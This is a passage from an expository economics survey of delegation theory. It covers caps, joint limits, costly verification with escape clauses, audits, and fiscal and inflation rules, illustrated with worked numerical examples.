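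Frankel shows that ranking is the best rule for a principal who wants to guard against the worst possible agent and knows only that the agent prefers higher actions in higher states. Under any rule, some possible agent cares so much about the overall mix of actions that it chooses the same mix whatever the states are, such as the mix with the largest total allowed. Such an agent uses its information only to decide which project gets which size. Headquarters does at least as well by fixing the list of sizes itself, because both sides agree on how to match sizes to markets. Paying the agent would not help in the worst case, since headquarters doesn't know how much the agent cares about money.

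When decisions come one at a time, the manager cannot rank markets it has not yet seen, but headquarters can give it a list of sizes to use once each. For two projects, the best sizes are 0.375 and 0.625, and the loss per project is 0.068, slightly more than the 0.0625 under a sequential budget. Honest use of the list requires more agreement between the manager and headquarters than ranking does. If the first market is middling, the manager has to judge whether the next is likely to be better or worse, and two people who would rank known markets the same way can disagree about that. Frankel's result for these lists therefore assumes squared losses, under which only the expected state matters.

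Frankel (2023) studies a similar choice of limits in hiring. A hiring manager learns things in interviews that test scores don't show, but may also favor applicants for bad reasons. The firm can let the manager hire any group whose average test score is high enough. The manager can then hire someone with a weak score, but only if stronger scores in the rest of the group make up for it.

### The shape of a joint limit

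Separate caps on two projects permit every combination inside a square. Headquarters can do better by also limiting the total, even when the two states are independent. Suppose each cap is 0.9. When both caps bind, the right sizes are both above 0.8 and average 0.9. Limiting the total to 1.77 cuts off the corner of the square, so the manager has to cut 0.03. The manager usually takes all of it from the project with the smaller right size, where the manager minds the cut less. That right size averages only 0.87, so on average the cut brings the project closer to it. The gain is small in this example, but separate caps could never produce it, because under them the manager sets both large projects at 0.9 and doesn't reveal which matters more.

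Finding the best shape is much harder with several decisions, since there are so many shapes to try. Thereze and Vaidya (2026), in *Delegated Contracting*, draw on a result by Kleiner (2025) that replaces the search over shapes with a search over payoffs. Let p be the list of sizes that the manager would like, one for each project. Under squared losses the manager chooses the permitted list a that gives the largest value of

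2a·p − |a|²,

where a·p is the sum of the products and |a|² is the sum of the squares. Call this largest value V(p). It is a convex function of p, because it is the highest of a family of flat planes, one for each permitted a. It also cannot exceed |p|², which is what the manager gets with full discretion. Kleiner's result is that these two properties are enough. Any convex function below |p|² corresponds to some rule that headquarters could impose, if it can use lotteries. The slope of V gives the average sizes built, and the risk in the lottery accounts for any remaining difference in the manager's payoff.

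Kleiner also gives conditions under which the best permitted set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of two permitted combinations, just as a set with no gap does for a single decision. Alonso and colleagues found that an interval is best when the agent's preferences are uncertain. With several decisions, and for broad classes of such uncertainty, some convex set always gives the best worst-case payoff. They also found that if the agent and the principal agree on enough of the decisions, the principal should leave all of them unrestricted.

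Sometimes the same facts determine several decisions. Koessler and Martimort (2012), in *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*, study two decisions with squared losses and find that delegation always has some value if the agent's bias differs between the two decisions. By contrast, a single cap has no value once the bias reaches 0.5.

Suppose one state θ gives the right size of both a factory and its sales force, and the manager's bias is 0.5 on the factory and 0.9 on the sales force. Separate caps are useless, and headquarters would fix both sizes at 0.5 and lose 0.083 on each. But it could offer a choice between two packages:

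| Package | Factory | Sales force | Chosen when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.41 | 0.51 | θ is below 0.185 |
| High | 0.56 | 0.46 | θ is above 0.185 |

The high package is larger on average, but the manager has to accept a smaller sales force to get it. The manager doesn't find this worthwhile in the poorest markets, so headquarters learns something about θ from the choice. The loss falls to 0.079 per decision. Koessler and Martimort describe the spread between the two decisions as a costly screening device. It works a little like a payment, because a small spread adds almost nothing to the loss of headquarters, which would like the two sizes to be equal, but matters to the manager, who wants a larger sales force than factory. *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions* finds that under the best rule, both the average and the spread change steadily with the state, without jumps.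 The paper also compares this rule with separate control of each decision and concludes that principals who control different parts of an agent's work learn more if they cooperate.

The best policy may also limit a decision on which both sides agree, to contain the effect of a conflict over another decision. Galperti (2015) shows this in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, where an agent divides a fixed sum among several categories and each can have a floor or a cap. For example, a floor on maintenance leaves less money for the new projects that the manager favors.

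### Choosing among separate projects

The manager often brings headquarters one project from a list that headquarters never sees. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) traces the standard model of this problem to Armstrong and Vickers (2010). Headquarters announces in advance which kinds of project it will accept, and it can check what a proposed project is worth to itself and to the manager.

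Suppose the manager has five projects, each equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1 to headquarters, and the manager's own preferences among them are unrelated to that value. If headquarters accepts any project, it gets 0.5 on average. The best of the five is worth 0.83 on average. If headquarters accepts only projects worth at least 0.585, it gets 0.74 on average. It has to turn down some projects that are better than nothing, because the manager might otherwise choose them over better ones.

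This temptation is greatest for the projects the manager likes most. If headquarters rejects the manager's favorite, the manager will probably have another project to propose, but if it rejects one the manager barely prefers to doing nothing, it will probably get no other proposal. Headquarters should therefore demand more value from a project that benefits the manager more.

Hajiaghayi and Shin report that Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) proved that some threshold, even one that ignores the manager's benefit, always secures at least half of what headquarters would get by seeing every project and choosing for itself. They linked the problem to a known result about a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each on the spot.

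The argument is short when the projects' values are independent. The threshold τ is half the expected value of the best project, and p is the probability that at least one project passes.

1. Whenever a project passes, headquarters gets at least τ. This contributes pτ.
2. A project worth more than τ is sure to be proposed if no other project passes, which happens with probability at least 1 − p. The expected excess over τ is therefore at least 1 − p times the expected excess of the best project, and that is at least τ. This contributes (1 − p)τ.

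Together these guarantee τ, which is half of the ideal, whatever the manager's preferences are. If all the projects' values come from the same distribution, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e of the ideal, or about 63 percent. In the example with five projects, the threshold achieves 89 percent, well above both bounds.

Headquarters needs to know how likely different values are to set the threshold. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single agent, no rule that ignores these probabilities can guarantee any fixed share of the ideal. The guarantee also disappears if headquarters cannot check what a proposal is worth and can only allow or forbid particular projects beforehand. Competition between agents can help because an agent whose proposal loses gets nothing, but how much depends on what each agent knows and how similar the agents are.

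### A maximum price for each quantity

Thereze and Vaidya study a firm's purchasing division, which chooses both a quantity and a price when buying from a supplier whose costs it doesn't know. The division knows how useful the good is but is too willing to spend the firm's money. It offers the supplier a menu of quantities and prices, and the supplier picks an option or walks away. Headquarters cannot talk to the supplier and can only restrict what the division may offer.

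Headquarters and the division disagree about how much to buy, but both want to buy any given amount as cheaply as possible. Headquarters therefore has no reason to interfere with how the division bargains. Thereze and Vaidya prove that, under a standard condition on how the division's valuation is distributed, the best rule lets the division offer its preferred menu when its valuation is below a cutoff. Above the cutoff, the division has to offer the menu it would have chosen at the cutoff.

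For example, let b now stand for the division's valuation of the firm's full requirement, uniformly distributed between 0 and $10 million. Suppose headquarters values the good at half as much. Supplying the full requirement costs the supplier between $2.5 million and $5 million, with all values equally likely, and the cost rises with the square of the quantity. The best cutoff is then $3.3 million. As with a single cap, this equals headquarters' average valuation in the cases where the cutoff binds.

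Headquarters could enforce this by inspecting every menu the division offers, but inspecting the final deal is easier. Headquarters can publish a maximum price for each quantity and let the division offer anything at or below those prices.

| Share of the full requirement | Maximum price |
|---|---|
| 20% | $0.20 million |
| 40% | $0.68 million |
| 60% | $1.26 million |
| 67% or more | $1.48 million |

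Under a single spending cap of $1.48 million, the division could pay all of it for 40 percent of the requirement, more than twice the price the schedule allows.

Thereze and Vaidya prove that the price schedule works as well as control over the menus if higher-cost suppliers are more common than lower-cost ones. If low-cost suppliers are more common, a division that wants to buy too much may be able to get around the schedule by leaving the middle quantities off its menu. Low-cost suppliers then move up to a larger order, and high-cost suppliers move down to a smaller one. If enough suppliers move up, the division buys more than headquarters intended without exceeding a permitted price.

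## Handling requests beyond the limit: checks and escape clauses

Under the best cap in the running example, a manager whose market warrants a project of size 1 can build only 0.9. Headquarters would approve the larger project if it knew the facts, but a manager in a weaker market would make the same request. A costly check lets headquarters tell the two apart and refuse only the large projects that the market doesn't warrant, whereas a cap rules out all of them.

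*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies a firm whose outside investor cannot see its profit unless someone pays for an audit. If audits cannot be random, the best contract looks like ordinary debt, in which the firm promises a fixed payment and is audited only when it does badly and defaults. An insurance deductible works similarly, because the insurer investigates large losses and the policyholder absorbs small ones without filing a claim.

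Townsend's contracts rely on payments. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, added checks to the delegation problem, which has no payments.

### A cap with an escape clause

Headquarters chooses a cap c and a higher threshold t. The manager can build anything up to c without explanation. If the manager asks for more, headquarters pays φ to learn the state. It approves exactly the right size if that size is above t. Otherwise headquarters rejects the request, and the manager gets only what the manager would have built without asking.

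A manager whose right size is between c and t therefore stays at the cap. Headquarters accepts this because a small error costs less than a check. At the threshold the two costs are equal:

(t − c)² = φ.

The distance between the cap and the threshold is thus √φ, the size of error at which the loss equals the cost of a check. If φ is 0.0025, headquarters should pay for a check only when the project would otherwise be more than 0.05 too small.

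Rules like this are common. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (2016), the working-paper version, gives the example of salespeople who can offer discounts up to a certain percentage but need a supervisor's approval for larger ones. Capital budgets and fiscal rules often have escape clauses too.

The escape clause also lowers the best cap. As before, the cap should equal the average state among those in which it binds. The highest states no longer count toward that average, because headquarters now handles them by checking.

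### Why uniform states give an all-or-nothing answer

Suppose headquarters checks every state above t, and t is at least 2b. The best cap for the remaining states is t − b, which binds over a range 2b wide. If headquarters lowers t slightly, the cap and this range move down with it, but the range stays the same width. The only net change is that headquarters checks slightly more states, at a cost of φ each, and gives the manager discretion in slightly fewer, where it was losing b² each.

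Checking is therefore worthwhile only if φ is below b². If φ is higher, headquarters should never check, and the best cap is 1 − b. If φ is lower, headquarters should keep lowering t until the manager has no discretion left. It then fixes the size at t/2 for all states below t. Since the distance between the fixed size and t must be √φ, the fixed size is √φ and checks begin at 2√φ. The expected loss is

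(2√φ)³/12 + (1 − 2√φ)φ = φ − (4/3)φ^(3/2).

This is the loss under the best cap, b² − (4/3)b³, with √φ in place of b. The table shows the best rule of this type when the bias is 0.1.

| Cost of a check φ | Size allowed without a check | States that headquarters checks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.02 | above 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | above 0.10 | 0.0023 |
| 0.0064 | 0.08 | above 0.16 | 0.0057 |
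| above 0.0100 | anything up to 0.9 | none | 0.0087 |

Whether headquarters should check depends on the manager's bias, but once headquarters checks, the bias no longer affects its loss. Checks are therefore most valuable with strongly biased managers. When the bias is 0.5 or more, checks that cost 0.01 cut headquarters' loss from 0.083 to 0.0087.

Even when checks cost very little, headquarters should leave some states unchecked. A project of size √φ is within √φ of the right size in every state between 0 and 2√φ, so its loss there never exceeds the cost of a check. Headquarters can safely allow this project without a check, because a manager who wants larger projects has no reason to understate the right size. Halac and Yared prove more generally that checking every state is never optimal.

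### When large needs are rare

In the uniform example, 90 percent of states are above the threshold, so the "escape clause" applies most of the time. The rule takes a more familiar form, with the clause as an exception, when high states are rare. Suppose the density of states is 2(1 − θ), which falls steadily to zero at θ = 1. The bias is again 0.1, and a check costs 0.0225, more than twice b².

Without checks, the best cap is 0.8. The project in the highest state is then 0.2 too small, a loss of 0.04, which is more than the 0.0225 cost of a check. As headquarters lowers the threshold for checking, the cap falls more slowly than the threshold, so the error at the threshold shrinks. When the threshold is about 0.92 and the cap about 0.77, the error is 0.15, and the resulting loss equals the cost of a check.

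| State θ | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.67 | 88.9% | The manager builds θ + 0.1 |
| 0.67 to 0.92 | 10.4% | The manager builds 0.77 |
| Above 0.92 | 0.7% | Headquarters checks and approves θ |

The escape clause lowers the expected loss by only about 0.3 percent because headquarters rarely uses it. It matters more when it applies, since a manager in the highest state would otherwise have to build a project 20 percent too small.

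### Checking only the middle

Headquarters could also allow some large projects without a check while checking smaller ones. This can work better than a cap with an escape clause, even though it seems perverse.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and a check costs 0.011, so the best cap is 0.9 and an escape clause is not worthwhile. Headquarters now lets the manager build any size up to 0.5, or exactly 0.9, without a check. A manager who wants a size between those two must request a check, and the request fails if the state is below 0.6.

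| State θ | Size built | Average loss, including checks | Average loss under a cap of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | θ + 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0033 | 0.0100 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | θ, after a check | 0.0110 | 0.0100 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 2θ − 0.7, after a check | 0.0143 | 0.0100 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |

The expected loss falls from 0.0087 to 0.0079. In the states that headquarters checks, the checks cost more than they save. They are still worthwhile because they restrain managers in states between 0.4 and 0.6, who would otherwise build up to 0.7. These managers settle for 0.5 because they would fail a check and 0.9 is too large even for them. Headquarters also avoids the cost of checking the states above 0.8.

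Halac and Yared use a similar rule to prove that an escape clause is not always best. Their version is slightly simpler and sometimes gives a checked manager less than the right size. In the running example, the rule in the table beats every cap, with or without an escape clause, when a check costs between about 0.0084 and 0.015.

When checks are cheap, this approach no longer works. The unchecked large size must be at least what the manager wants in the highest checked state. Otherwise, a manager in that state would choose the large size to avoid the check. In the example, managers in states just above 0.8 therefore build almost 0.1 too much. The harm from this overspending doesn't shrink as checks get cheaper, so at some point it is better to check those managers too. Halac and Yared use this argument to prove that when φ is low enough, a cap with an escape clause is the best among rules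 without random checks. In the running example, their condition guarantees this for φ below b³/3, or about 0.0003, but the rule may remain best at somewhat higher costs.

If the agent always wants the largest action available, the complication disappears, because the agent would never settle for a smaller action to avoid a larger one. An escape clause is then best whenever checks are worthwhile. Harris and Raviv (1996) assumed a manager with these preferences in their model of capital budgets.

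### Promises that headquarters would rather break

If headquarters checks only the middle, it must approve some projects that it knows are too large. In state 0.75, headquarters learns from the check that the right size is 0.75, but under the rule it approves 0.8. If it approved only 0.75, the manager would do better to skip the check and take 0.9, which is closer to the manager's preferred size of 0.85.

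Halac and Yared therefore consider a headquarters that can promise to check on request but cannot promise how it will use the result. It always approves the right size after a check, and it sets the best limit it can for managers who don't ask. They prove that in this case, whenever checks are worthwhile, the best rule is a cap with an escape clause, whatever the checks cost.

This result may explain why escape clauses are so common, but even an escape clause needs some commitment. In the uniform example with φ = 0.0025, headquarters fixes the size at 0.05 and turns down requests in states below 0.1. Suppose a manager in state 0.08 requests a check anyway. Once headquarters has paid for the check, both sides prefer 0.08 to 0.05. If managers expect headquarters to give in, everyone with a state above 0.05 will ask. Headquarters will then infer that those who don't ask need only 0.025 on average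 and lower the fixed size. This leads still more managers to ask, and the process repeats until headquarters checks almost everyone.

This process stops if asking is costly for the manager. If a check costs the manager 0.0025 as well, the manager asks only in states above about 0.024, and headquarters loses 0.0024 instead of 0.0023. A request would have to cost the manager 0.0125 to restore the original threshold of 0.1. Halac and Yared note that a principal with limited commitment may want requests to be costly for the agent, whereas one with full commitment would make them free.

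### Making requests burdensome instead of checking them

A principal can also deter requests without checking them, by making them burdensome. *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2009) studies a principal who can require an agent to do useless work, such as paperwork, before taking certain actions. The paperwork reveals nothing by itself. It acts like a fee on large projects, except that nobody receives any money.

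In the running example, paperwork that imposes a burden of 0.2 per unit of project size on the manager would remove the effect of the bias, just as a payment of that amount would. But the average burden would be 0.1. If headquarters has to raise the manager's pay to compensate, it spends more than ten times the 0.0087 it loses under the best cap. Such paperwork is worthwhile only if headquarters' loss from a wrong size is at least about 12 times the manager's.

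This fits the more general finding in the published version, *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2017), that such burdens are more likely when the principal is more sensitive to the choice than the agent. Ambrus and Egorov think this may be why large organizations seem more bureaucratic. They also found that a higher minimum wage can lead to more useless work, because the employer cannot lower pay and instead imposes burdens until the job is no more attractive than before. *Money burning in the theory of delegation* (Amador and Bagwell, 2020) gives sufficient conditions for an optimal rule to include such waste.

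Headquarters can use a check to distinguish justified requests from unjustified ones, whereas a burden falls on both. Paperwork that helps headquarters evaluate a request also burdens the person making it, so the length of a form alone does not show which purpose it serves.

### Audits after the manager has acted

Headquarters can also let the manager build first and audit some projects later. An audit comes too late to change the size of the project, so it influences the manager only through the threat of a penalty. A check before building needs no penalty, because headquarters can refuse an unjustified request.

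Suppose headquarters tells the manager to build the right size and audits each project with probability p. If the size was wrong, the manager suffers a penalty P, measured in the same units as its loss. By building θ + b instead of θ, the manager avoids a loss of b². The audit deters this if

pP ≥ b².

With a bias of 0.1 and audits of 5 percent of projects, the penalty must be at least 0.2, which is 20 times what the manager gains by overspending. A penalty of 0.2 hurts the manager as much as a project about 0.45 away from the size the manager prefers.

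If headquarters can impose such a penalty, audits can replace the cap. The manager builds the right size in every state, and headquarters pays only for the audits, which cost φb²/P per project on average. This is less than the loss under the best cap as long as φ is below (1 − 4b/3)P, or 0.87P in the example. If an audit costs 0.1, auditing every large request is far too expensive, but auditing each project with 5 percent probability and a penalty of 0.2 costs only 0.005 per project on average.

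The calculation assumes that an audit can establish what the manager knew when choosing the project's size. If headquarters sees only how the project turned out, it may punish the manager for bad luck. Headquarters must also be able to impose the penalty. If its harshest option is a reprimand that hurts the manager by less than b², even auditing every project won't deter overspending, and headquarters still needs a cap.

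When fines are impossible, the principal usually penalizes the agent by treating them less favorably in the future. In *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), the principal disciplines a biased agent through checks, a lighter workload and dismissal. Reducing the workload helps even when checks are cheap.

### Random checks before approval

Headquarters can combine the two approaches by checking only some requests before it approves them. Townsend showed that random checks can be better than guaranteed ones, because the threat of a check keeps the agent honest while headquarters avoids most of the cost of checking. If headquarters can make the penalty for lying severe enough, it needs to check only very rarely.

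Suppose headquarters asks the manager to report the right size, usually builds that size, and cancels the project if a check exposes a false report. In the running example, it then has to check about 1 percent of reports of 1, 3 percent of reports of 0.6, and half of reports of 0.2. Large requests need fewer checks because the managers who make them have more to lose if headquarters cancels the project.

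Headquarters has to be willing to carry out its threat to cancel the project. If the right size is 0.5 and the manager reports 0.6, canceling gives headquarters a loss of 0.25, while approving 0.5 gives it no loss. Halac and Yared raise the further problem that it is hard to see whether headquarters checked with the promised probability, even though it is easy to see whether it carried out a requested check.

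In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) asks which of these promises matters most. A regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm and can pay for an inspection that reveals how clean the firm's technology is. The firm always wants a looser limit and can shut down if the limit is too strict, so the harshest penalty is a limit that would make it shut down.

With full commitment, the regulator gives the cleanest firms a common limit without inspection, inspects the middle group at random, and lets the dirtiest firms shut down. A firm that passes an inspection gets a looser limit than it would without one. This rewards honest reports, because a firm that lied would fail the inspection.

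If the regulator can commit only to the limits, its best policy uses no random inspections. It can still make inspections credible by announcing that if it skips an inspection that a firm's report calls for, the firm will face an impossibly strict limit. The firm would then shut down and the regulator would gain nothing, so the regulator has a reason to inspect. If it can commit only to inspections, it may have to inspect some dirty firms that it would rather exclude. It never does better this way than by committing only to the limits, and sometimes does worse, so a regulator that can commit to only one should choose the limits.

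### When a check may fail

So far, every check has revealed the state. Suppose instead that one check in ten finds nothing in the uniform example with φ = 0.0025. When a check is inconclusive, headquarters could let the manager build up to 0.9, as it would without checks. Its expected loss then rises from 0.0023 to about 0.0031, still much less than the 0.0087 under a cap alone.

But a manager in a poor market now has a reason to ask, because the check might fail. To deter these requests, headquarters could build nothing when a check shows that the right size is below 0.1, since turning down an unjustified request and building 0.05 as usual is no longer enough.

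Inaccurate checks are a bigger problem because headquarters will sometimes punish an honest manager. Online sellers face this risk when they ask buyers to prove that they qualify for an offer. Ball and Kattwinkel describe verification services that ask identifying questions or request documents such as a student ID, which a genuine student may not have at hand. Halac and Yared expect their results to hold, with some adjustment, if checks are accurate enough. A very inaccurate check only adds a burden for the person making the request.

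### How checking should change over time

A manager whose request fails can often try again with a new one. Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, study a company's board and a chief executive who is looking for another firm to buy. Each period the chief executive finds one new target and learns whether it is good or bad. The company can make only one deal. The board wants a good target, but the chief executive wants a deal either way.

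If checks are cheap and there is plenty of time, the board should set a deadline and, until then, approve only targets that the chief executive reports as good. It checks each favorable report with some probability, and if it catches a lie, it never approves a deal. Otherwise, it accepts whatever target is available at the deadline.

Let a deal be worth 1 to the chief executive, and let u be the expected value of continuing to search next period. With a discount factor of δ, waiting is worth δu today. A chief executive who passes off a bad target as good gets the deal with probability 1 − x, so the board needs

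x = 1 − δu.

As the deadline approaches, the chief executive becomes more confident of getting a deal soon and has more to lose by lying, so the board can check less often. For example, suppose a quarter of targets are good, δ is 0.9, a good deal is worth 1 to the board and a bad one nothing, and a check costs 0.5. The best deadline is then period 14, and the board checks 31 percent of favorable reports in period 1, 24 percent in period 10 and 10 percent in period 13.

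This pattern can reverse if time is short and a bad deal is worse for the board than no deal. The board then risks a loss if it promises to accept any deal at the deadline. When the conflict is large, it should check every favorable report in the last period, as it would under an escape clause with a single decision. It can check less in earlier periods, because the chief executive still has future chances to lose.

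If a check costs more than a good deal is worth, the board may still use checks, but only later in the search. At first it discourages lies by rejecting some favorable reports at random and ending the search. Expecting later checks makes the chief executive more willing to wait, since they ensure the board approves any good target found at that stage.

Li and Libgober cite evidence that boards tend to supervise chief executives less closely over time. This fits their main result, but boards may also supervise less because they have learned to trust the chief executive. Their model leaves out that explanation because the board in it knows the chief executive's preferences from the start.

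## Bands and escape clauses in fiscal and monetary rules

Headquarters can hold a manager to a spending limit by refusing to pay for anything above it. A government that limits its own deficit has no one above it to enforce the limit, so it can break the limit or change the law. Economists have still applied the delegation model to governments and central banks, at first assuming that limits hold and later asking what happens when they don't.

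### The temptation to spend now

The principal and the agent can be the same person at different times. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study someone who will divide an income between spending now, c, and saving, k. When planning ahead, this person wants to maximize

θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W are the benefits of spending and saving, and θ measures how badly the person will need money now. When the time comes, the person learns θ but gives the future only a weight β, which is below 1, and maximizes θU(c) + βW(k). The planner is the principal, and the same person at the moment of spending is the agent.

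Amador and his colleagues prove that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving. Suppose the need θ is never above 1.5 and β is 0.8. A person with a need of 1.3 wants to spend what the planner would choose for a need of 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6. No possible need justifies spending that much, so anyone who does is overspending.

A minimum-saving rule is the complete solution if and only if

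F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

rises with θ up to the point where the minimum starts to bind. This is the earlier condition for leaving no gap, with (1 − β)θ in place of the constant bias b. As with the best cap on projects, the best minimum is what the planner would choose knowing only that the minimum binds.

Amador and colleagues apply the same result to a government that values public services more than its citizens do. The minimum on saving then becomes a cap on public spending. The table shows the best cap when U and W are logarithms and θ is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5.

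| Government overvalues public services by | Cap on public spending, as a share of all resources | Share of states with discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 58% | 73% |
| 25% | 56% | 50% |
| 67% | 52% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% |

Governments may have such a bias because a party that expects to be voted out in a few years gets more from money it spends now than from money it leaves to its successors.

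### A cap on inflation

A central bank can share society's goals and still create too much inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages before the bank acts. Once wages are fixed, extra inflation lowers unemployment, so the bank is tempted to create it. But workers and firms foresee this and agree on higher wages, so the economy ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment.

If a central bank knew no more than the public, society could prescribe its policy. In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) studied how much discretion the bank should have when it does know more. They found that, for a broad class of economies, society should cap inflation and let the bank choose freely below the cap. The cap should be lower when the bank is more tempted to inflate.

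In their main example, unemployment equals U + x − π, where π is inflation, x is the inflation that people expected, and U is unemployment when expectations are correct. Society's loss is proportional to

(U + x − π)² + (π − θ)²,

and only the bank sees the state θ. The bank therefore chooses π = (U + x + θ)/2. The table applies these equations to a case in which θ is uniform between −2 and 6 percent. If the bank could commit to the best policy, inflation would vary between 0 and 4 percent and average 2 percent.

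| U, in percentage points | Average inflation without a limit | Best permitted range | Share of the time at the cap | Average inflation with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0 to 4% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.7 to 3.3% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 1.2 to 2.8% | 62% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 1.6 to 2.4% | 82% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 2% only | 100% | 2.0% |

Only the top of each range restrains the bank, because the bottom is what the bank would choose anyway in the lowest state. Athey and colleagues therefore treat a range and a cap as equivalent.

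A range raises expected inflation in this example. When U is 1 or 2, people who understand the bank's temptation expect inflation of about 2.5 percent, half a point above the middle of the range. Fixing inflation at 2 percent would remove that half point, but the bank could no longer respond to the state. With U at 2, society's average loss is 8.2 under the best range, 9.3 if inflation is always 2 percent, and 10.7 without a limit.

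These figures assume that people know exactly how tempted the bank is. If they don't, a range could weaken expectations further, because it gives people no single number to plan around. But a bank with a single number almost always misses it, and people may stop taking it seriously.

Central banks have chosen different compromises. The Bank of Canada aims for 2 percent inflation, the middle of a range from 1 to 3 percent. The Bank of England also aims for 2 percent, and its governor must write a public letter explaining any miss of more than one percentage point. The European Central Bank targets 2 percent with no range around it.

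The European Central Bank began in 1998 with a rule closer to the cap in the model, defining price stability as inflation below 2 percent. It later aimed for "below, but close to" 2 percent, and in 2021 it adopted a target that treats inflation above and below 2 percent as equally undesirable. By then, inflation had been too low for most of a decade. A cap is the right limit for a bank that is tempted to inflate, but it doesn't help one that is struggling to raise inflation, and it may lead people to expect too little inflation.

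### Limits that a government can break

The number of countries with fiscal rules, which limit deficits, debt or spending, rose from seven in 1990 to 92 in 2015. But governments comply only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures cited in Halac and Yared's *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (2022). Their model drops the assumption that governments obey the limits. The government can borrow any amount, and society can respond only with a penalty, which has a maximum size and hurts the public as well as the government.

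Society can then set either a limit loose enough that the government never wants to break it, or a tighter one that the government will break when its needs are great. The tighter limit can be best, but only if penalties are weak and great needs are rare.

The project model can show both options. In the earlier case, large needs are rare, with a density of 2(1 − θ), and the bias is 0.1. The best cap would be 0.8 if the agent could not exceed it. Suppose instead that the agent can exceed the cap by accepting a penalty that lowers each side's payoff by P.

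| Penalty P | Lowest cap that the agent never breaks | Best cap | Chance that the agent breaks the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 1.05 | 0.97 | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.4% |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.1% |
| 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0% |

With weak penalties, the best cap is looser than 0.8 and the agent occasionally breaks it. As penalties get harsher, the principal can tighten the cap and the agent breaks it less often. Halac and Yared therefore recommend tightening a fiscal limit when enforcement improves. If all states are equally likely, breaches would be too frequent to be worth allowing, and the principal should choose a cap that the agent never breaks.

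They also find that society should impose either no penalty or the largest one available. Moderate penalties for moderate breaches would be worse, because they hurt the public without keeping as many governments within the limit.

Breaches are more common where legal and political institutions are weak, where limits are strict, and after bad shocks to the budget. This pattern fits the model, but it would also appear if the rules were simply failing, since governments find limits hardest to respect in bad times. The size of real penalties is also uncertain. European Union countries that break the rules pay 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more interest on average than those that comply, but some of this difference may exist because countries with weak finances are more likely to break the rules.

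A breach can also weaken the limit itself. Chile's government broke its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration went on ignoring it. Halac and Yared (2017), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Self-Enforcement*, study governments whose only penalty for a breach is this loss of discipline. The government overspends for a time, and then discipline returns. Governments stay within the limit to avoid this overspending.

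### When high needs tend to last

In the models so far, each year's needs are independent of the last year's. But a war or a recession usually affects several budgets in a row. Halac and Yared (2014) show in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* that the best rule then depends on the past.

Suppose a government's needs are either low or high, with an 80 percent chance of staying the same next year. Society announces that heavy spending this year will lead to a looser limit next year. A loose limit does harm when needs are low, because the government will overspend, and the government knows this. A government with low needs today has an 80 percent chance of facing that harm, compared with 20 percent for a government with high needs. The looser limit therefore discourages a government with low needs from pretending that they are high. If needs were independent from year to year,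 both governments would face the same expected harm, and the looser limit would not help deter this pretense.

Under this rule, discipline erodes after years of high needs and returns as soon as needs are low. In the long run, repeated periods of lax limits can leave the government with as much debt as it can carry.

The rule also requires an unusual commitment, because society must allow overspending next year that it would by then prefer to prevent. If each year's government can rewrite the rule for the following year, the best rule it can set is a debt limit that depends on its current debt and last year's needs.

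### Limiting the action or the outcome

A fiscal or monetary rule can limit either the policymaker's action or the outcome. A government controls its spending more closely than its deficit, which also depends on the economy. Similarly, a central bank sets an interest rate but can only influence inflation.

In *Instrument-Based vs. Target-Based Rules*, Halac and Yared (2018) find that limiting the outcome is better than limiting the policy instrument if and only if the agent's information is precise enough. A central bank that could predict inflation perfectly would always hit its target, so society could threaten a severe penalty for missing and never have to impose it. But if the bank had no private information, flexibility would have no benefit, and society should prescribe the interest rate.

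When a central bank controls inflation imperfectly, a society that limits inflation will sometimes punish the bank for bad luck. Suppose society punishes inflation above 4 percent and the bank aims for 2 percent. Inflation will exceed 4 percent about 2 percent of the time if the standard deviation of the bank's forecast errors is 1 percentage point, and about 16 percent of the time if it is 2 points. Limits on outcomes are less attractive when the agent is more biased, because society has to punish it more often to restrain it.

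The best rule combines the two by relaxing the limit on the action whenever the outcome is acceptable. For example, a central bank might have to follow a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy, unless it meets an inflation target. Some economists and policymakers favored this approach after the 2008 financial crisis, when the US Federal Reserve departed from the Taylor rule but inflation stayed near its target. Halac and Yared (2022) reach the same conclusions in the published version, using a standard model of a central bank.

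### The EU's tolerance band

The EU's 2024 fiscal rules limit both actions and outcomes. They set a maximum growth rate for each government's net expenditure and keep the older deficit ceiling of 3 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Net expenditure excludes items such as one-off measures and the part of unemployment benefits that rises in recessions. According to the Council of the EU, these exclusions keep fluctuations outside a government's direct control from affecting net expenditure.

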